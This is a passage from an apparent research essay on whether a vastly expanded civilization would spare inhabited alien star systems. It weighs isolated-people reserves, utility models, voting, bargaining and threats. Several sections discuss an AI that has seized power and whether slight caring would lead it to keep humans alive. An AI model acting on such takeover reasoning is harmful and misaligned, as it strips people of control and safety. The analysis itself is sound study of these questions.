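Brazil gives up far more. Since 1987 its policy has been to find out where isolated groups live, keep outsiders off their land, and make contact only when a group is in danger. The Javari Valley, which has more known isolated groups than anywhere else in the country, is a reserve of about 85,000 square kilometres, or 1% of Brazil. Several thousand Indigenous people who have outside contact also live there, so the land is not set aside only for the isolated groups. Enforcement is weak, and illegal fishermen, loggers and gold miners keep getting in. In 2022, men involved in illegal fishing near the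 reserve murdered Bruno Pereira, a Brazilian expert on isolated peoples, and Dom Phillips, a British journalist.

In Peru, a 2006 law set up reserves for isolated peoples and restricts what anyone may extract from them, but the law itself makes an exception when the state declares a natural resource to be a public necessity. Companies already extract gas from the Camisea field, part of which lies inside one of these reserves.

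Ecuador's voters did better, at least in what they agreed to give up. In 2023 about 59% of them chose to stop drilling for oil in part of Yasuní National Park, where the isolated Tagaeri and Taromenane live. The state oil company had warned that this would lose $13.8 billion in income over two decades, or more than half a percent of the country's output each year. That share is thousands of times larger than one millionth, although many people were voting for the forest and the climate as much as for the people living there. The court had allowed a year for the shutdown, but by the end of it the government had barely begun closing wells and said it would need until 2029.

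These cases suggest that restraint is fairly dependable when the land is worth little to anyone, and much less so when there is gas under it. An inhabited star system would be more like North Sentinel, in that it would be a small share of everything humans could own. But it could be more like Camisea for the settlers who reach it, if they are not allowed to take any other star nearby. Isolated peoples are also human, and there are governments and campaigners who recognise them as such. Aliens would have to rely on concern that extended well beyond humans.

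### Asking people about aliens

Surveys about extraterrestrials could help here, but the usual questions are whether aliens exist and how people would react to finding them. The answers reveal little about how much people would sacrifice for them.

In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), Jung Yul Kwon and colleagues asked 501 people online to imagine an announcement that scientists had found alien microbes, and to write about how they and the rest of humanity would react. Another 256 people read a real newspaper story, either about possible fossil microbes in a meteorite from Mars or about scientists creating synthetic life. A program counted the emotional words in the responses. Reactions to alien life were much more positive than negative, and more positive than reactions to synthetic life. People also expected to take the news better than humanity as a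 whole would.

This is weak evidence of moral concern. The participants were pleased about a discovery, but people can be delighted to find a new kind of beetle and still kill it for a collection. Nobody asked the participants to give anything up, and the aliens were only microbes. A useful experiment would describe an inhabited star system, tell participants what they would have to give up to leave it alone, and vary both the sacrifice and the inhabitants. It would still measure only what people say about star systems that aren't theirs, but it could show whether sympathy disappears when the aliens are ugly.

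### Harm on a larger budget

When the dispute about AI kindness resumed on a forum in 2024, one participant accepted that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal rights, but thought this proved nothing. The participant's reason was that humans spend vastly more on meat, milk and eggs, presumably against the animals' wishes. To show that a powerful being will treat you well, you have to show that its other motives won't outweigh whatever small kindness it has.

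The figures for nature support this objection. UNEP estimates that activities that harm nature received $7.3 trillion in 2023, more than 30 times as much as nature-based solutions. Of that, $4.9 trillion was private finance and $2.4 trillion was public subsidies, nearly half of them for fossil fuels. The total was nearly 7% of world output.

Christiano already answers this with his point about cows, which people kill for a real gain. Most of the $7.3 trillion likewise goes to things people want, such as electricity, food and transport, and the damage to nature is a side effect. The private part of the estimate also counts money by the kind of activity it finances, regardless of what a company does to limit the harm. The 30-to-1 ratio therefore compares spending on things people want for themselves with spending on helping nature. It does not show what people would do if they could have those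 things without harming nature.

People hurt animals for quite small gains, but this cruelty is very little evidence about whether they would give up a millionth of their income to prevent harm, which is what the argument depends on. Everyday life rarely offers a choice at a price that low. Suppose that keeping hens in decent conditions adds five cents to the price of an egg, and that someone who earns $50,000 and eats 280 eggs a year refuses to pay it. They save $14 a year, or 280 millionths of their income. Their refusal shows that they won't give up that much for hens, but they might still give up a millionth, which is five cents a year.

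The reply therefore holds against this objection on two conditions. First, the gain has to be trivial to whoever is deciding, which it may not be for the settlers with only one star in reach. Second, the harm has to be a by-product. Some people who hunt for sport or torment animals for fun want the harm itself, so making everything else abundant would not remove their reason to do it.

Another participant questioned the first condition by asking how many of your children would have to be at risk of starving before you killed a dog for meat. Most parents would not need many, but that is an enormous gain, and the argument never claimed that kindness would survive it. Someone else answered that billionaires have all the meat they could want and buy land for nature reserves, whereas struggling people cannot afford to. The dog example had a more troubling second half. If you could turn all matter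 and energy into descendants, and cared about each of them as you care about your children, then using another star to make more of them would never be a trivial gain, however much you already owned.

### Where concern stops

The same participant's main complaint was that Christiano had overrated human kindness. Humans have included Francis of Assisi, who preached to the birds, and Spinoza, who saw nothing wrong with using animals as we please. Gandhi and Hitler each had millions of fairly ordinary followers. Kindness depends on whom people count as part of their group, and toward outsiders it can be zero.

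Figures on charitable giving show some concern for beings who can give nothing back. Local charities receive three times as large a share of donations as international ones, but people do give to strangers abroad, and also to animals and wild places. The average can be above zero even if most people would give nothing. If nine people in ten cared nothing for aliens and the tenth would give up a ten-thousandth of their wealth, the average for equally wealthy people would be ten millionths, though the tenth person might have no say in how aliens are treated.

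An average of spending on good causes leaves out hostility. Perpetrators of genocide have used soldiers, trains and labour to kill people who posed no threat to them, and often continued when they badly needed those resources elsewhere. This form of the in-group objection can't be answered by saying that people harm the weak only for gain, because by any ordinary accounting the killers were making themselves poorer.

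It is unclear how often the objection would apply to aliens. Most of the hatreds behind genocides have drawn on grievances such as old quarrels or lost land, and humans would have no such history with aliens. But people can also learn to fear or despise a group they have never met.

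## Does caring a little mean giving up a little?

People already give well over a millionth of their income to others. But the argument's third premise, that people who care about something will spend on it, has to hold for owners of whole galaxies, who would be vastly richer than anyone alive today. The premise is easiest to test on a single decision-maker who owns everything within reach.

The main objection came from a commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that an AI that had seized power might still keep humans alive if it cared about them slightly, because this would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. The commenter replied that there is "a fallacy in going from 'slight caring' to 'slight percentage of resources allocated.'"

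The commenter gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. That person eats only peaches, rather than keeping 1% of the pantry for apples. Even someone who likes variety might never buy an apple. If apples are only their tenth favourite fruit, they could rotate through their top five. The commenter concluded that an agent who cares slightly about something normally spends nothing on it, unless its values have some extra feature, such as strongly diminishing returns.

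For an owner who always has a better use for a star system, the aliens would be the apples.

### Three ways of caring a little

Suppose the owner puts a small weight *w* on the aliens and 1 − *w* on everything else, and leaves the aliens a share *y* of all resources. With linear values, the total value is

(1 − *w*)(1 − *y*) + *wy*.

Moving a unit to the aliens gains *w* and loses 1 − *w*, so the owner does best with *y* = 0 whenever *w* is below one half. The fruit buyer puts a weight of 0.05/5.05, or about 1%, on apples and buys none, and would still buy none at a weight of 49%.

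Logarithmic values are a standard way to represent diminishing returns. Each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, however much the owner already has. The total is now

(1 − *w*) ln(1 − *y*) + *w* ln *y*.

The owner does best when the gain from giving the aliens slightly more, *w*/*y*, equals the loss to everything else, (1 − *w*)/(1 − *y*), which happens when *y* = *w*. With a weight of one millionth, the owner gives the aliens exactly a millionth of the universe, or can give less if less is enough to spare them all.

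This formula slightly overstates the case for sparing the aliens, because ln *y* falls without limit as *y* approaches zero, which makes leaving them nothing infinitely bad. But the result also holds if their survival has a fixed value *v*, on a scale where 0.01 is worth about as much as becoming 1% richer. Giving up a share *c* of everything then lowers the owner's utility by −ln(1 − *c*), which is almost exactly *c* when *c* is small, so the owner spares the aliens whenever *v* is greater than *c*. The diminishing returns on the owner's other goals protect the aliens.

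An owner with a side constraint against destroying the aliens follows a rule instead of adding them into a total. Most people who hold such rules would break them if the sacrifice were large enough, so the rule needs a threshold. Setting the threshold at *w* makes the comparison fair. The owner then spares the aliens if the sacrifice is no more than *w*, and above that the rule no longer applies.

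The table shows what each owner does with a weight of one millionth, using three of the earlier costs for a universe where one system in ten has microbes.

| What sparing them all requires | Cost | Linear values | Logarithmic values | Side constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their planets' sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Spares none | Spares all | Spares all |
| Their planets' matter | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Spares none | Spares all | Spares all |
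| Their whole systems for good | 0.1 | Spares none | Spares one in 100,000 | Need not spare any |

Real values may lie somewhere between linear and logarithmic. Suppose the owner has square-root returns, so that four times the resources are worth twice as much. The same calculation then gives *y* ≈ *w*², so an owner who gives the aliens a weight of one millionth would leave them about a trillionth of the resources. That isn't enough to provide even the sunlight in the first row. So showing that people have some diminishing returns isn't enough, because mild ones can still leave the aliens with almost nothing.

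### When a bigger universe doesn't help

A linear owner might still spare aliens if the owner values them enough. Suppose the owner values leaving an inhabited system alone as much as having *v* systems to use. The owner leaves it alone if *v* is above one and takes it if *v* is below one. This choice doesn't depend on how many systems the owner already has, so an owner of ten systems who would take the aliens' system would also take it if they owned 10²².

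An owner with logarithmic values would mind losing one system out of ten but would hardly notice losing one out of 10²². This helps only if the number of inhabited worlds doesn't grow too. An owner with linear values would mind both losses equally. The commenter pointed out that if saving Earth means giving up one galaxy, that may be a billionth of the total, but it is still a hundred billion suns. By Ord's count of the reachable universe, a billionth is 20 galaxies, and even a trillionth is at least a billion stars. Häggström objected to Bostrom's compromise on much the same grounds.

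Another commenter under Greenblatt's post estimated what a linear owner gives up by keeping humans alive in their biological form. The commenter assumed that a kilogram of matter could carry out 10³⁵ computing operations a second, and that a minimally comfortable human needs 100 times their own weight in matter. On those assumptions, one second of one person's life uses up about as much computing as all of today's computers could do in three billion years. An owner with logarithmic values might not mind this much, since plenty of computing would be left, but a linear owner who wants computing would count every second as a loss.

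A fixed price can also become too low as the economy grows. A commenter under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a forum copy of Yudkowsky's essay, imagined an AI that would pay $1 for your survival. That might be enough while air and food are free. Once machines are taking the Earth apart, keeping you alive requires a sealed habitat, which costs more than the AI would pay.

Diminishing returns aren't always safe either. Some ways of ranking outcomes don't simply add up the value of the lives in each world. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas show that, under certain circumstances, many of these rankings become just as sensitive to extra lives as simple addition.

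Suppose someone's values grow with the logarithm of the total number of happy lives anywhere, so each added life matters slightly less than the one before. If *N* such lives already exist out of reach, creating *n* more brings the value to ln(*N* + *n*). When *N* is a million times *n*, the last life created is worth 99.9999% as much as the first, so this person behaves like someone with linear values. Since most of the universe probably lies beyond the part we can observe, *N* could easily be that large.

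This problem affects people who want to do as much good as possible and count good things wherever they are. People who want a pleasant life for themselves don't have it, because happy strangers beyond the horizon don't make their own lives more pleasant. The aliens might therefore be safer with a selfish owner who is easily satisfied than with a very conscientious one.

### The billionaire and the $77

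Yudkowsky remarks that Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, won't send you $77. That is the same share of Arnault's fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output, so his refusal looks at first like a counterexample to the argument.

But Yudkowsky was making a narrower argument. In a clarification at the end of the essay, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published, he explains that he was answering people who think superintelligent machines will leave Earth alone just because the Solar System is large, whether or not the machines care about us. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky says the outcome depends almost entirely on that condition and very little on the $170 billion. Spending at random wouldn't help you either, because Arnault's money would cover only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more possible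 things to spend $77 on than that.

The owner in the comparison therefore has a kindness share of zero. The comparison refutes the idea that wealth alone makes the weak safe, but that idea was never part of the argument about aliens. The comparison also doesn't show what an owner with a kindness share of a millionth would do.

One commenter on the forum copy put Arnault's gifts to charity at around $100 million, which is about 0.06% of $170 billion, or 1.3 million times the $77. Another argued that he turns strangers down because there are so many of them, and giving $77 to everyone alive would cost over $600 billion. The same commenter thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

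A reply to this was that nothing makes humans special among the possible recipients, since other species and every earlier generation of machines could ask for the same favour. This is a fair point about how thinly slight concern can spread, but in the logarithmic case *w* already accounts for it, because the weights on all the owner's concerns must add up to one. An owner with a trillion equal concerns gives each a weight of one trillionth.

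Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had chosen the wrong comparison, because people on Earth aren't asking for a gift. In the commenter's version, you found a company that makes $77 a year, Arnault seizes it and builds it up until it makes $170 billion a year, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree. Aliens would have an even better case, since they would be asking to keep a star they already had. Many people object much more strongly to taking than to failing to give, and for them a side constraint describes the choice better than a donation does.

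### A share or a price

Greenblatt replied to the fruit example that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He used "slight caring" to mean caring enough to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He would call the attitude to apples a slight preference.

Greenblatt then distinguished two kinds of concern. A person with a fixed-share concern would still give up a billionth of their resources if they learned they were far richer than they had thought. A person with a fixed-price concern would give up a fixed amount, so the fraction shrinks as their fortune grows. He predicted fixed-share concern.

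This reply is partly a matter of definition. If caring a little means being willing to give up a billionth, then people who care a little will automatically spend something, but it becomes harder to show that people do care a little. We can't tell from the figures for aid and charity alone, because someone willing to give a fixed amount and someone willing to give a fixed share of their wealth could give the same sum at today's level of wealth.

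The difference between giving a fixed share and giving a fixed amount would eventually be enormous. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun puts out 20 trillion times as much. An owner of 10²² such stars would have about 10³⁵ times the power we use now. Foreign aid is 0.15% of world output. If that reflects a fixed amount we are willing to give, the same amount would be only about 10⁻³⁸ of the owner's resources.

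Greenblatt supported the fixed share by arguing that people often care about more than how matter ends up arranged. He thought that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get an extra galaxy, or kill aliens for their belongings when leaving them alone would take so little. Joe Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), which refers to an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, describes niceness in a similar way. Carlsmith argues that anyone whose ethics is only a preference for the right pattern of matter is "on the omnicide train with Clippy and Bentham", because existing creatures are unlikely to be in that pattern. In his description, a nice person who wakes up in an alien civilization doesn't begin by killing everyone, even if they are strong enough to get away with it.

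These examples count against linear values, but they support a side constraint more than a fixed share. People who would refuse to kill everyone on a planet in exchange for a galaxy wouldn't first work out what percentage of their wealth the galaxy represents. The examples are also guesses about choices no one has faced.

The commenter with the peaches accepted part of Greenblatt's answer. They thought caring in relative terms sensibly described some common human behaviour, but was a bad fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They found it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share humans' insensitivity to scale, because a mind that thought that way in general would be bad at many other things.

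That concession helps aliens more than it helps humans facing a misaligned AI, because human values would decide the aliens' fate. But it helps the aliens only if a human-aligned AI treats the insensitivity as part of what people want, and some people might ask the AI to correct it as a mistake.

### Giving as people get richer

One way to tell a fixed share from a fixed price is to see how giving changes with wealth. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* is an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future. It argues against the hope that abundance will make people altruistic by satisfying all their selfish wants. Billionaires give barely a greater fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class does, although they are many orders of magnitude richer.

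The argument about aliens requires only that the share people give not collapse as they get richer, even if it doesn't grow. That share hardly changes between the middle class and billionaires, which is what logarithmic values predict. With a fixed price, billionaires would give about the same number of dollars as everyone else. Even Arnault's 0.06% is about 600 times Christiano's millionth.

Giving in the United States has also kept pace with income. It has stayed at around 2% of national output for about half a century, while income per person more than doubled. Other evidence suggests that people give a smaller share as they get richer. Donor governments gave about half a percent of their national income in aid in the early 1960s and 0.26% in 2025, after becoming several times richer. Africans give a larger share of their income than Europeans do. Jette Bredahl Jacobsen and Nick Hanley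 (2009) pooled 46 surveys of what people would pay to conserve biodiversity and found that the amount rose with income, but less than in proportion. Religion, politics and the Cold War also affect these comparisons, so none of them isolates the effect of wealth.

Together, they suggest that human concern lies between a fixed share and a fixed price, and probably closer to the fixed share. But small departures from a fixed share matter a great deal if wealth grows enough. The table starts from the 0.15% of world output that goes to foreign aid and assumes the owner becomes 10³⁵ times richer.

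| When wealth rises tenfold, giving rises | Share given at 10³⁵ times today's wealth |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 7.9 times | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6.3 times | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3.2 times | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Not at all | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸ |

The owner in the third row could still give up the 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ that leaves common microbes their sunlight, but the owner in the fourth row could not give up nearly that much. Nobody can extrapolate this far with any confidence, because the step from a household with $100,000 to a billionaire with $100 billion covers only six tenfold increases, and the table covers 35.

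Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI gives another reason for caution. He imagines someone defending the idea of easygoing AI by citing a smart friend with no great ambitions, and replies that nobody has ever offered the friend the universe. Someone with no power over distant galaxies has had no reason to form wishes about them, so people who seem easily satisfied today could find a use for the billionth galaxy once they have the first. Forethought mentions people who might want to collect galaxies like stamps, valuing each new one nearly as much as the last.

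The extrapolation may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a single owner becomes 10³⁵ times richer. If the population grows along with its resources, each person might be only a few times richer than people are now, and the share might hardly change.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Insensitivity to scale is one of the better-known findings about how people value nature. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that the money would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The last group offered about 99% less per bird than the first.

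Other researchers have disputed how general this is. The economist Richard Carson argued that many such results come from badly designed surveys, and that people in better ones do pay more to get more. But they seldom pay in proportion, and sometimes they pay less. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) found that people gave more to save one sick child, shown with a name and a photograph, than to save a group of eight.

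Insensitivity to scale could help aliens or hurt them. Someone who is insensitive to scale will probably think of "a billionth of everything" as nothing, without picturing the 20 galaxies. But the number of inhabited worlds may leave them equally unmoved. If what people will give up doesn't grow with that number, they might gladly spare a handful of living worlds but balk at sparing 10²¹.

The way people divide their donations is further evidence against linear values. In 1997 the economist Steven Landsburg argued that a small donor who cares only about doing good should give everything to one charity. If a dollar does the most good at one charity, the next dollar almost certainly does too, because a small gift hardly changes how much that charity still needs. The peach buyer reasons the same way. But most donors spread their money across several charities, perhaps because they want to do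 their bit for each cause. A person who gives like that will probably leave something for a cause they care about less.

The linear model fits most people badly. In ordinary spending and giving, they behave more like someone with logarithmic values. Many would also accept a side constraint against killing beings they recognise as persons, which would help an alien civilization far more than it would help microbes. The linear model does fit some people, including committed utilitarians and perhaps the galaxy collectors.

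### Sacrifices too small to bother with

Even an owner with the right kind of values might never act on them. Greenblatt admits that people and organisations "basically never do a good job" of pursuing extremely small priorities that need few resources and are unconnected to anything else they are doing. If humanity decided to spend a trillionth of its output on something, the budget would be $118 a year, less than the cost of holding one meeting about it. Greenblatt thinks that an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this.

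The commenter who wrote about peaches raised a related problem. Suppose an agent cares less about saving the aliens than about something else, but its choices are slightly random, so it picks what it cares less about one time in a hundred. If a single quick decision is enough, it has a 1% chance of saving them. But if saving them takes a plan with several steps, the agent can change its mind at each one. If it had to make the same unlikely choice ten times in a row, the chance would fall to 10⁻²⁰.

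How serious these problems are depends on how the owner organises the expansion. If the owner decided separately about every inhabited system, and reconsidered whenever someone wanted the star, slight concern would have billions of chances to fail. The owner could instead instruct the ships, before they left, to go around any system with life in it. That would take very little effort, and the owner would only have to care enough to do it once.

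## What happens if only a minority cares?

A single owner who cared slightly about aliens could spare them with one instruction. But a civilization spread over billions of galaxies will probably have many owners, and most of them may not care at all. The fourth premise requires that the concern of a few still count, which depends on how the civilization turns its members' wishes into decisions.

Suppose everyone is equally rich, and 2% of people would each give up as much as 1% of what they own to have aliens left alone. The other 98% wish the aliens no harm but want the resources. Sparing all the aliens means leaving unused either a millionth of all resources, if inhabited systems are rare, or a tenth, if one system in ten has microbes and the 2% want whole systems left alone for good.

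### Votes and sums

In a majority vote on this question alone, the 2% who care lose. They would lose even if sparing the aliens took only a trillionth of the available resources, because a ballot doesn't record how much each voter stands to gain or lose. The same majority decides about every system, so the aliens aren't spared in any of them.

Adding up utilities takes the strength of people's wishes into account. Count each person's whole share of the resources as 1. Giving up a fraction *c* of everything then costs the average person *c*. If sparing the aliens is worth *v* to each of the 2%, the total is higher with the aliens alive when

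0.02*v* > *c*, or *v* > 50*c*.

If sparing the aliens takes a millionth of all resources, *v* must exceed 1/20,000. People who would give up 1% easily meet that threshold, but people who would give up only Christiano's millionth fall short by a factor of 50. In that case, a planner who decided on the inhabited systems one at a time would reach the same answer each time and take them all. If sparing the aliens takes a tenth, *v* must exceed five, so each of the 2% would have to value the aliens at over five times everything they own.

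There is also no agreed way to compare one person's utility with another's. A common method scores everyone's best outcome as 1 and their worst as 0, which keeps fanatics from dominating the total. On that scale *v* can't reach five, so the 2% couldn't save the systems with common microbes, however much they cared.

### Dividing the stars

The 2% could instead receive 2% of everything, which is 400 million of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. If life is spread evenly, only 2% of the inhabited systems would be in their share. To protect the rest, they could offer an empty system for each inhabited one, and an owner who doesn't care about aliens would have no reason to refuse an even trade. If inhabited systems make up a millionth of the total, the 2% would leave one part in 20,000 of their share unused, which is 1/200 of what they were willing to give up.

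If a tenth of all systems have life, the 2% who care can't protect them all by trading for systems of equal value, because the systems with life are worth five times everything the 2% own. If they used 1% of what they own to protect as many as possible, they would protect one in 500 of the systems with life.

The minority could protect far more worlds by buying only the inhabited planets and their sunlight, rather than whole star systems. The sunlight for every inhabited planet would take about two billionths of the minority's share, and the planets' matter would take 15 millionths. Conservation groups on Earth buy easements, under which a farmer keeps the land but sells the right to build on it. Similarly, an owner could keep a star but sell the right to build collectors that would block its planet's sunlight.

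Each person in the 2% also has a reason to let the others contribute instead. If there are 200 million of them, one person's contribution hardly changes how many worlds survive, and everyone who cares is pleased with the result whether or not they contributed. A pledge that binds people only if enough others sign it would help.

Owning a star system may not be enough to protect it. In 2016 the writer Terry Tempest Williams bought oil and gas leases on public land in Utah to keep the fuel in the ground, and the federal government cancelled them because she didn't intend to drill. A majority that disliked seeing stars go to waste could pass a similar rule. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that a majority can ban something it cares little about even if a minority values it highly, and a footnote gives MDMA and psychedelic drugs as examples.

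Dividing ownership also helps only if some of the owners care about aliens. If ten people chosen at random ended up owning everything, there would be an 82% chance that none of them did. With a hundred owners, the chance would be 13%.

### Bargains and vetoes

Swapping at par depends on many owners competing to trade. If one negotiator acts for the whole majority, the 2% may have to give up much more. The majority loses about a millionth of the universe by sparing the aliens, and the 2% would give up as much as 200 millionths to save them, so both sides gain from any amount in between. A common model, the Nash bargaining solution, selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which in a simple case like this splits the gains equally. The 2% would then give up about 100 millionths, which is 1/200 of their share and 100 times what they would give up at par. If they were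 willing to give up 10% of their share instead of 1%, they would end up giving about ten times as much, so they have a reason to hide how much they care.

In this model, gains are measured against what happens if the two sides don't agree. If people are free to take inhabited systems until everyone agrees to stop, the 2% must compensate the majority for leaving those systems alone. If the systems are off limits until everyone agrees to open them, the majority must persuade the 2% or go elsewhere.

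Antarctica shows that a minority can protect a place when its refusal is enough to block exploitation. In 1988, the governments that run the Antarctic Treaty negotiated a convention that would have allowed regulated mining. Australia and France refused to ratify it, which kept it from taking effect. The governments then agreed to ban mining, and until 2048 they can change that ban only by unanimous consent. If companies had been free to mine until every government objected, two countries could not have protected the continent this way.

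| Rule | Sparing costs a millionth | Sparing costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on this question alone | Aliens lose everywhere | Aliens lose everywhere |
| Adding up utilities | Aliens survive everywhere | Aliens lose everywhere |
| Division, with swaps at par | The 2% protect all, for 1/20,000 of their share | The 2% protect one system in 500 |
| A single bargain that splits the gains | The 2% protect all, for 1/200 of their share | The 2% protect at most one system in 500 |
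| Veto, with systems open until all agree to close them | The 2% must buy out every owner | The 2% can't afford to |
| Veto, with systems closed until all agree to open them | Aliens survive everywhere | Aliens survive everywhere |

The 2% would probably do best to bargain early. Forethought considers people who want a comfortable life first and then as much as possible of something else. While they are fairly poor, a deal that guarantees them the comfortable life gives them most of what they want. Once they are rich, they want every additional galaxy and are much harder to satisfy. Before any ships leave, nobody has settled in a system with life or grown fond of it. Nobody knows which systems have life either, so people could agree on a general rule without knowing whose property it would affect.

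### Trading on different values

The 2% can also offer things besides stars. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat because it's convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will donate 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about a great deal, and both think the world is better for it. Ord calls this moral trade, which is trade made possible by differences in people's moral views.

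His best-known real example is vote trading. A small single-issue party that holds the balance of power can support the government's main bills in return for the one policy it wants. Vote trading makes the aliens' prospects under majority rule much better. If the other 98% split evenly into two blocs that disagree about everything else, the 2% decide nearly every other vote, and either bloc might gladly give up a millionth of the universe for their support.

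Forethought lists other differences between groups that allow trade. Some might care more about nearby stars than distant ones, want their resources sooner, or mind risk less. The 2% could trade stars near home, where most people might want to live, for many more inhabited stars farther away.

Even if microbes are common, this kind of trade might save the whole systems they live in, but only on very good terms. If one system in ten has life, the 2% own empty systems that make up 1.8% of the total, and other people own inhabited systems that make up 9.8%. To save them all, the 2% would need to get about 5.4 inhabited systems for every empty one they gave up, and they would have nothing left for themselves.

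Some deals require hardly any sacrifice. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, if the collectors around a star leave a gap, the majority gets nearly all the light and the 2% get their living planet. Forethought similarly says that a minority concerned about digital minds could trade with an indifferent majority to improve those minds' welfare, if doing so required little sacrifice.

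Forethought is much less hopeful about trade between people with linear values who each have one very particular best use for matter. Someone who wants as much computing as possible, for example, will still swap one star for another, but won't accept less than a full star's worth in return. The 2% can therefore get stars from such people only by giving up resources of equal value.

People who care about the same things can be even harder to trade with. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob each want to devote the world's resources to worshipping a different god, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob. By the same reasoning, the 2% might find it easier to deal with an energy company than with altruists who want to replace alien microbes with happier beings.

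People who are easily satisfied might sell their distant galaxies for very little, mostly to people with linear values. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the population at large. By that estimate, if 2% of all people were altruists, a fifth of the buyers would be too. But many altruists with ambitions on that scale want to turn the stars into something good, which often conflicts with leaving them alone.

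### Rival bidders

The majority in the example will take any star, but other people might accept only inhabited ones. Biologists would want to study them, and settlers might like a planet that already has oxygen in its air. The galaxy collectors mentioned earlier might pay extra for a rarity.

Suppose that inhabited systems make up a millionth of the total, and that 1% of the population would give ten empty systems for each inhabited one. The 2% would have to match that offer to spare the aliens, which would take 1/2,000 of their share. In an all-out auction, the 1% could offer up to 10,000 empty systems for each inhabited one, and the 2% would have to give up half of everything they own to outbid them. If the 2% kept to their original limit, they could offer only 200 empty systems for each.

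Rarity keeps the price of inhabited systems low only if nobody else wants those systems in particular. If life were a thousand times rarer, both sides could bid a thousand times as much for each system, and winning would still take half the share. If only one planet in the reachable universe were inhabited, it might be the most expensive object there.

People who hate aliens can bid too. If one person in a thousand would spend everything to destroy them, the 2% would have to spend 5% of their share to stop it. Adding up utilities also gives weight to hatred. If those same people wanted the aliens dead 20 times as strongly as each of the 2% wanted them alive, the two wishes would cancel out. Carlsmith gives sadists as one reason for rejecting pure preference utilitarianism, the view that we should simply satisfy everyone's preferences as well as possible.

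### Threats

An extortionist doesn't have to hate aliens to threaten them. In another of Forethought's examples, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat a lot of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her what she wants. With aliens, the extortionist's demand would depend on how much the 2% were willing to pay, not on what the star was worth. If they paid once, someone else could make the same threat.

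It can be hard to tell a trade from a threat. Ord points out that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. People with no use for an inhabited system might claim it for the same reason. To avoid paying them, the 2% would need what Ord calls counterfactual trust, confidence that the other side would have gone ahead if nobody had paid. Ord thinks this trust is very hard to establish, because people often don't know what they would have done.

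Ord isn't very worried about these bad incentives, because people who found that their offers made things worse would stop making them. That is a good answer for trades but not for threats. Bob can refuse to pay Alice, but she may then hurt the animals, leaving him worse off than if she had never existed. If the 2% announced that they would never pay anyone, and everybody believed them, there would be no reason to threaten them. But somebody might doubt the announcement and test it by threatening the life on a few planets.

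*Convergence and Compromise* explains in its footnotes why threats to cause harm are the main worry. With the same resources, someone can usually get more leverage by threatening harm than by threatening to withhold or destroy something good. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and good and bad weighed equally, the future would lose at most two percentage points of its value. If bad things weighed a hundred times as much as good ones, that 1% would make the future worse than nothing.

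Existing laws against blackmail and extortion don't rule out every threat of this kind, which suggests, according to the same footnotes, that the line may be very difficult to draw. Forethought says it hasn't studied the problem closely. It adds that little has been published about threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

### One defector is enough

Even if the 2% reached a deal with every owner except one, that one could still destroy the aliens. A world is spared only if everyone who can reach it leaves it alone, because one ship is enough to destroy it and nobody can undo the destruction. If a thousand groups can reach a planet and each independently has a 99.9% chance of leaving it alone, the chance that they all do is 37%. With ten thousand groups, it falls to about one in 22,000. The risk also builds up over time. A planet with a one-in-a-billion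 risk of destruction each year has less than a 1% chance of surviving five billion years.

Astronomers have argued for half a century about a similar problem, in which humans are the ones who need protection. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), John Ball suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that we see no sign of it because it has set us aside in a kind of wilderness area or zoo.

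Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, argued that no explanation based on what aliens choose to do could be enough unless it applied to every civilization at every time. If the inhabitants of Vega III preferred contemplation to space travel in 600,000 BC, their descendants might have felt differently a thousand years later. Even if they never changed, this wouldn't explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. Hart calculated that a civilization whose ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light could cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that with stops along the way. A motive that kept 90% of civilizations at home would therefore not explain why none had settled Earth, since any of the others could have done so.

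*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) later called the same mistake the "monocultural fallacy." The fallacy is applying a motive that might fit one culture of one species to every culture of every species in the Galaxy's history.

Duncan Forgan tested whether a shared rule could spread from one civilization to the next. A signal travels no faster than light, so an older civilization can shape a younger one's customs from the start only if

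*c*²*t*² > *d*²,

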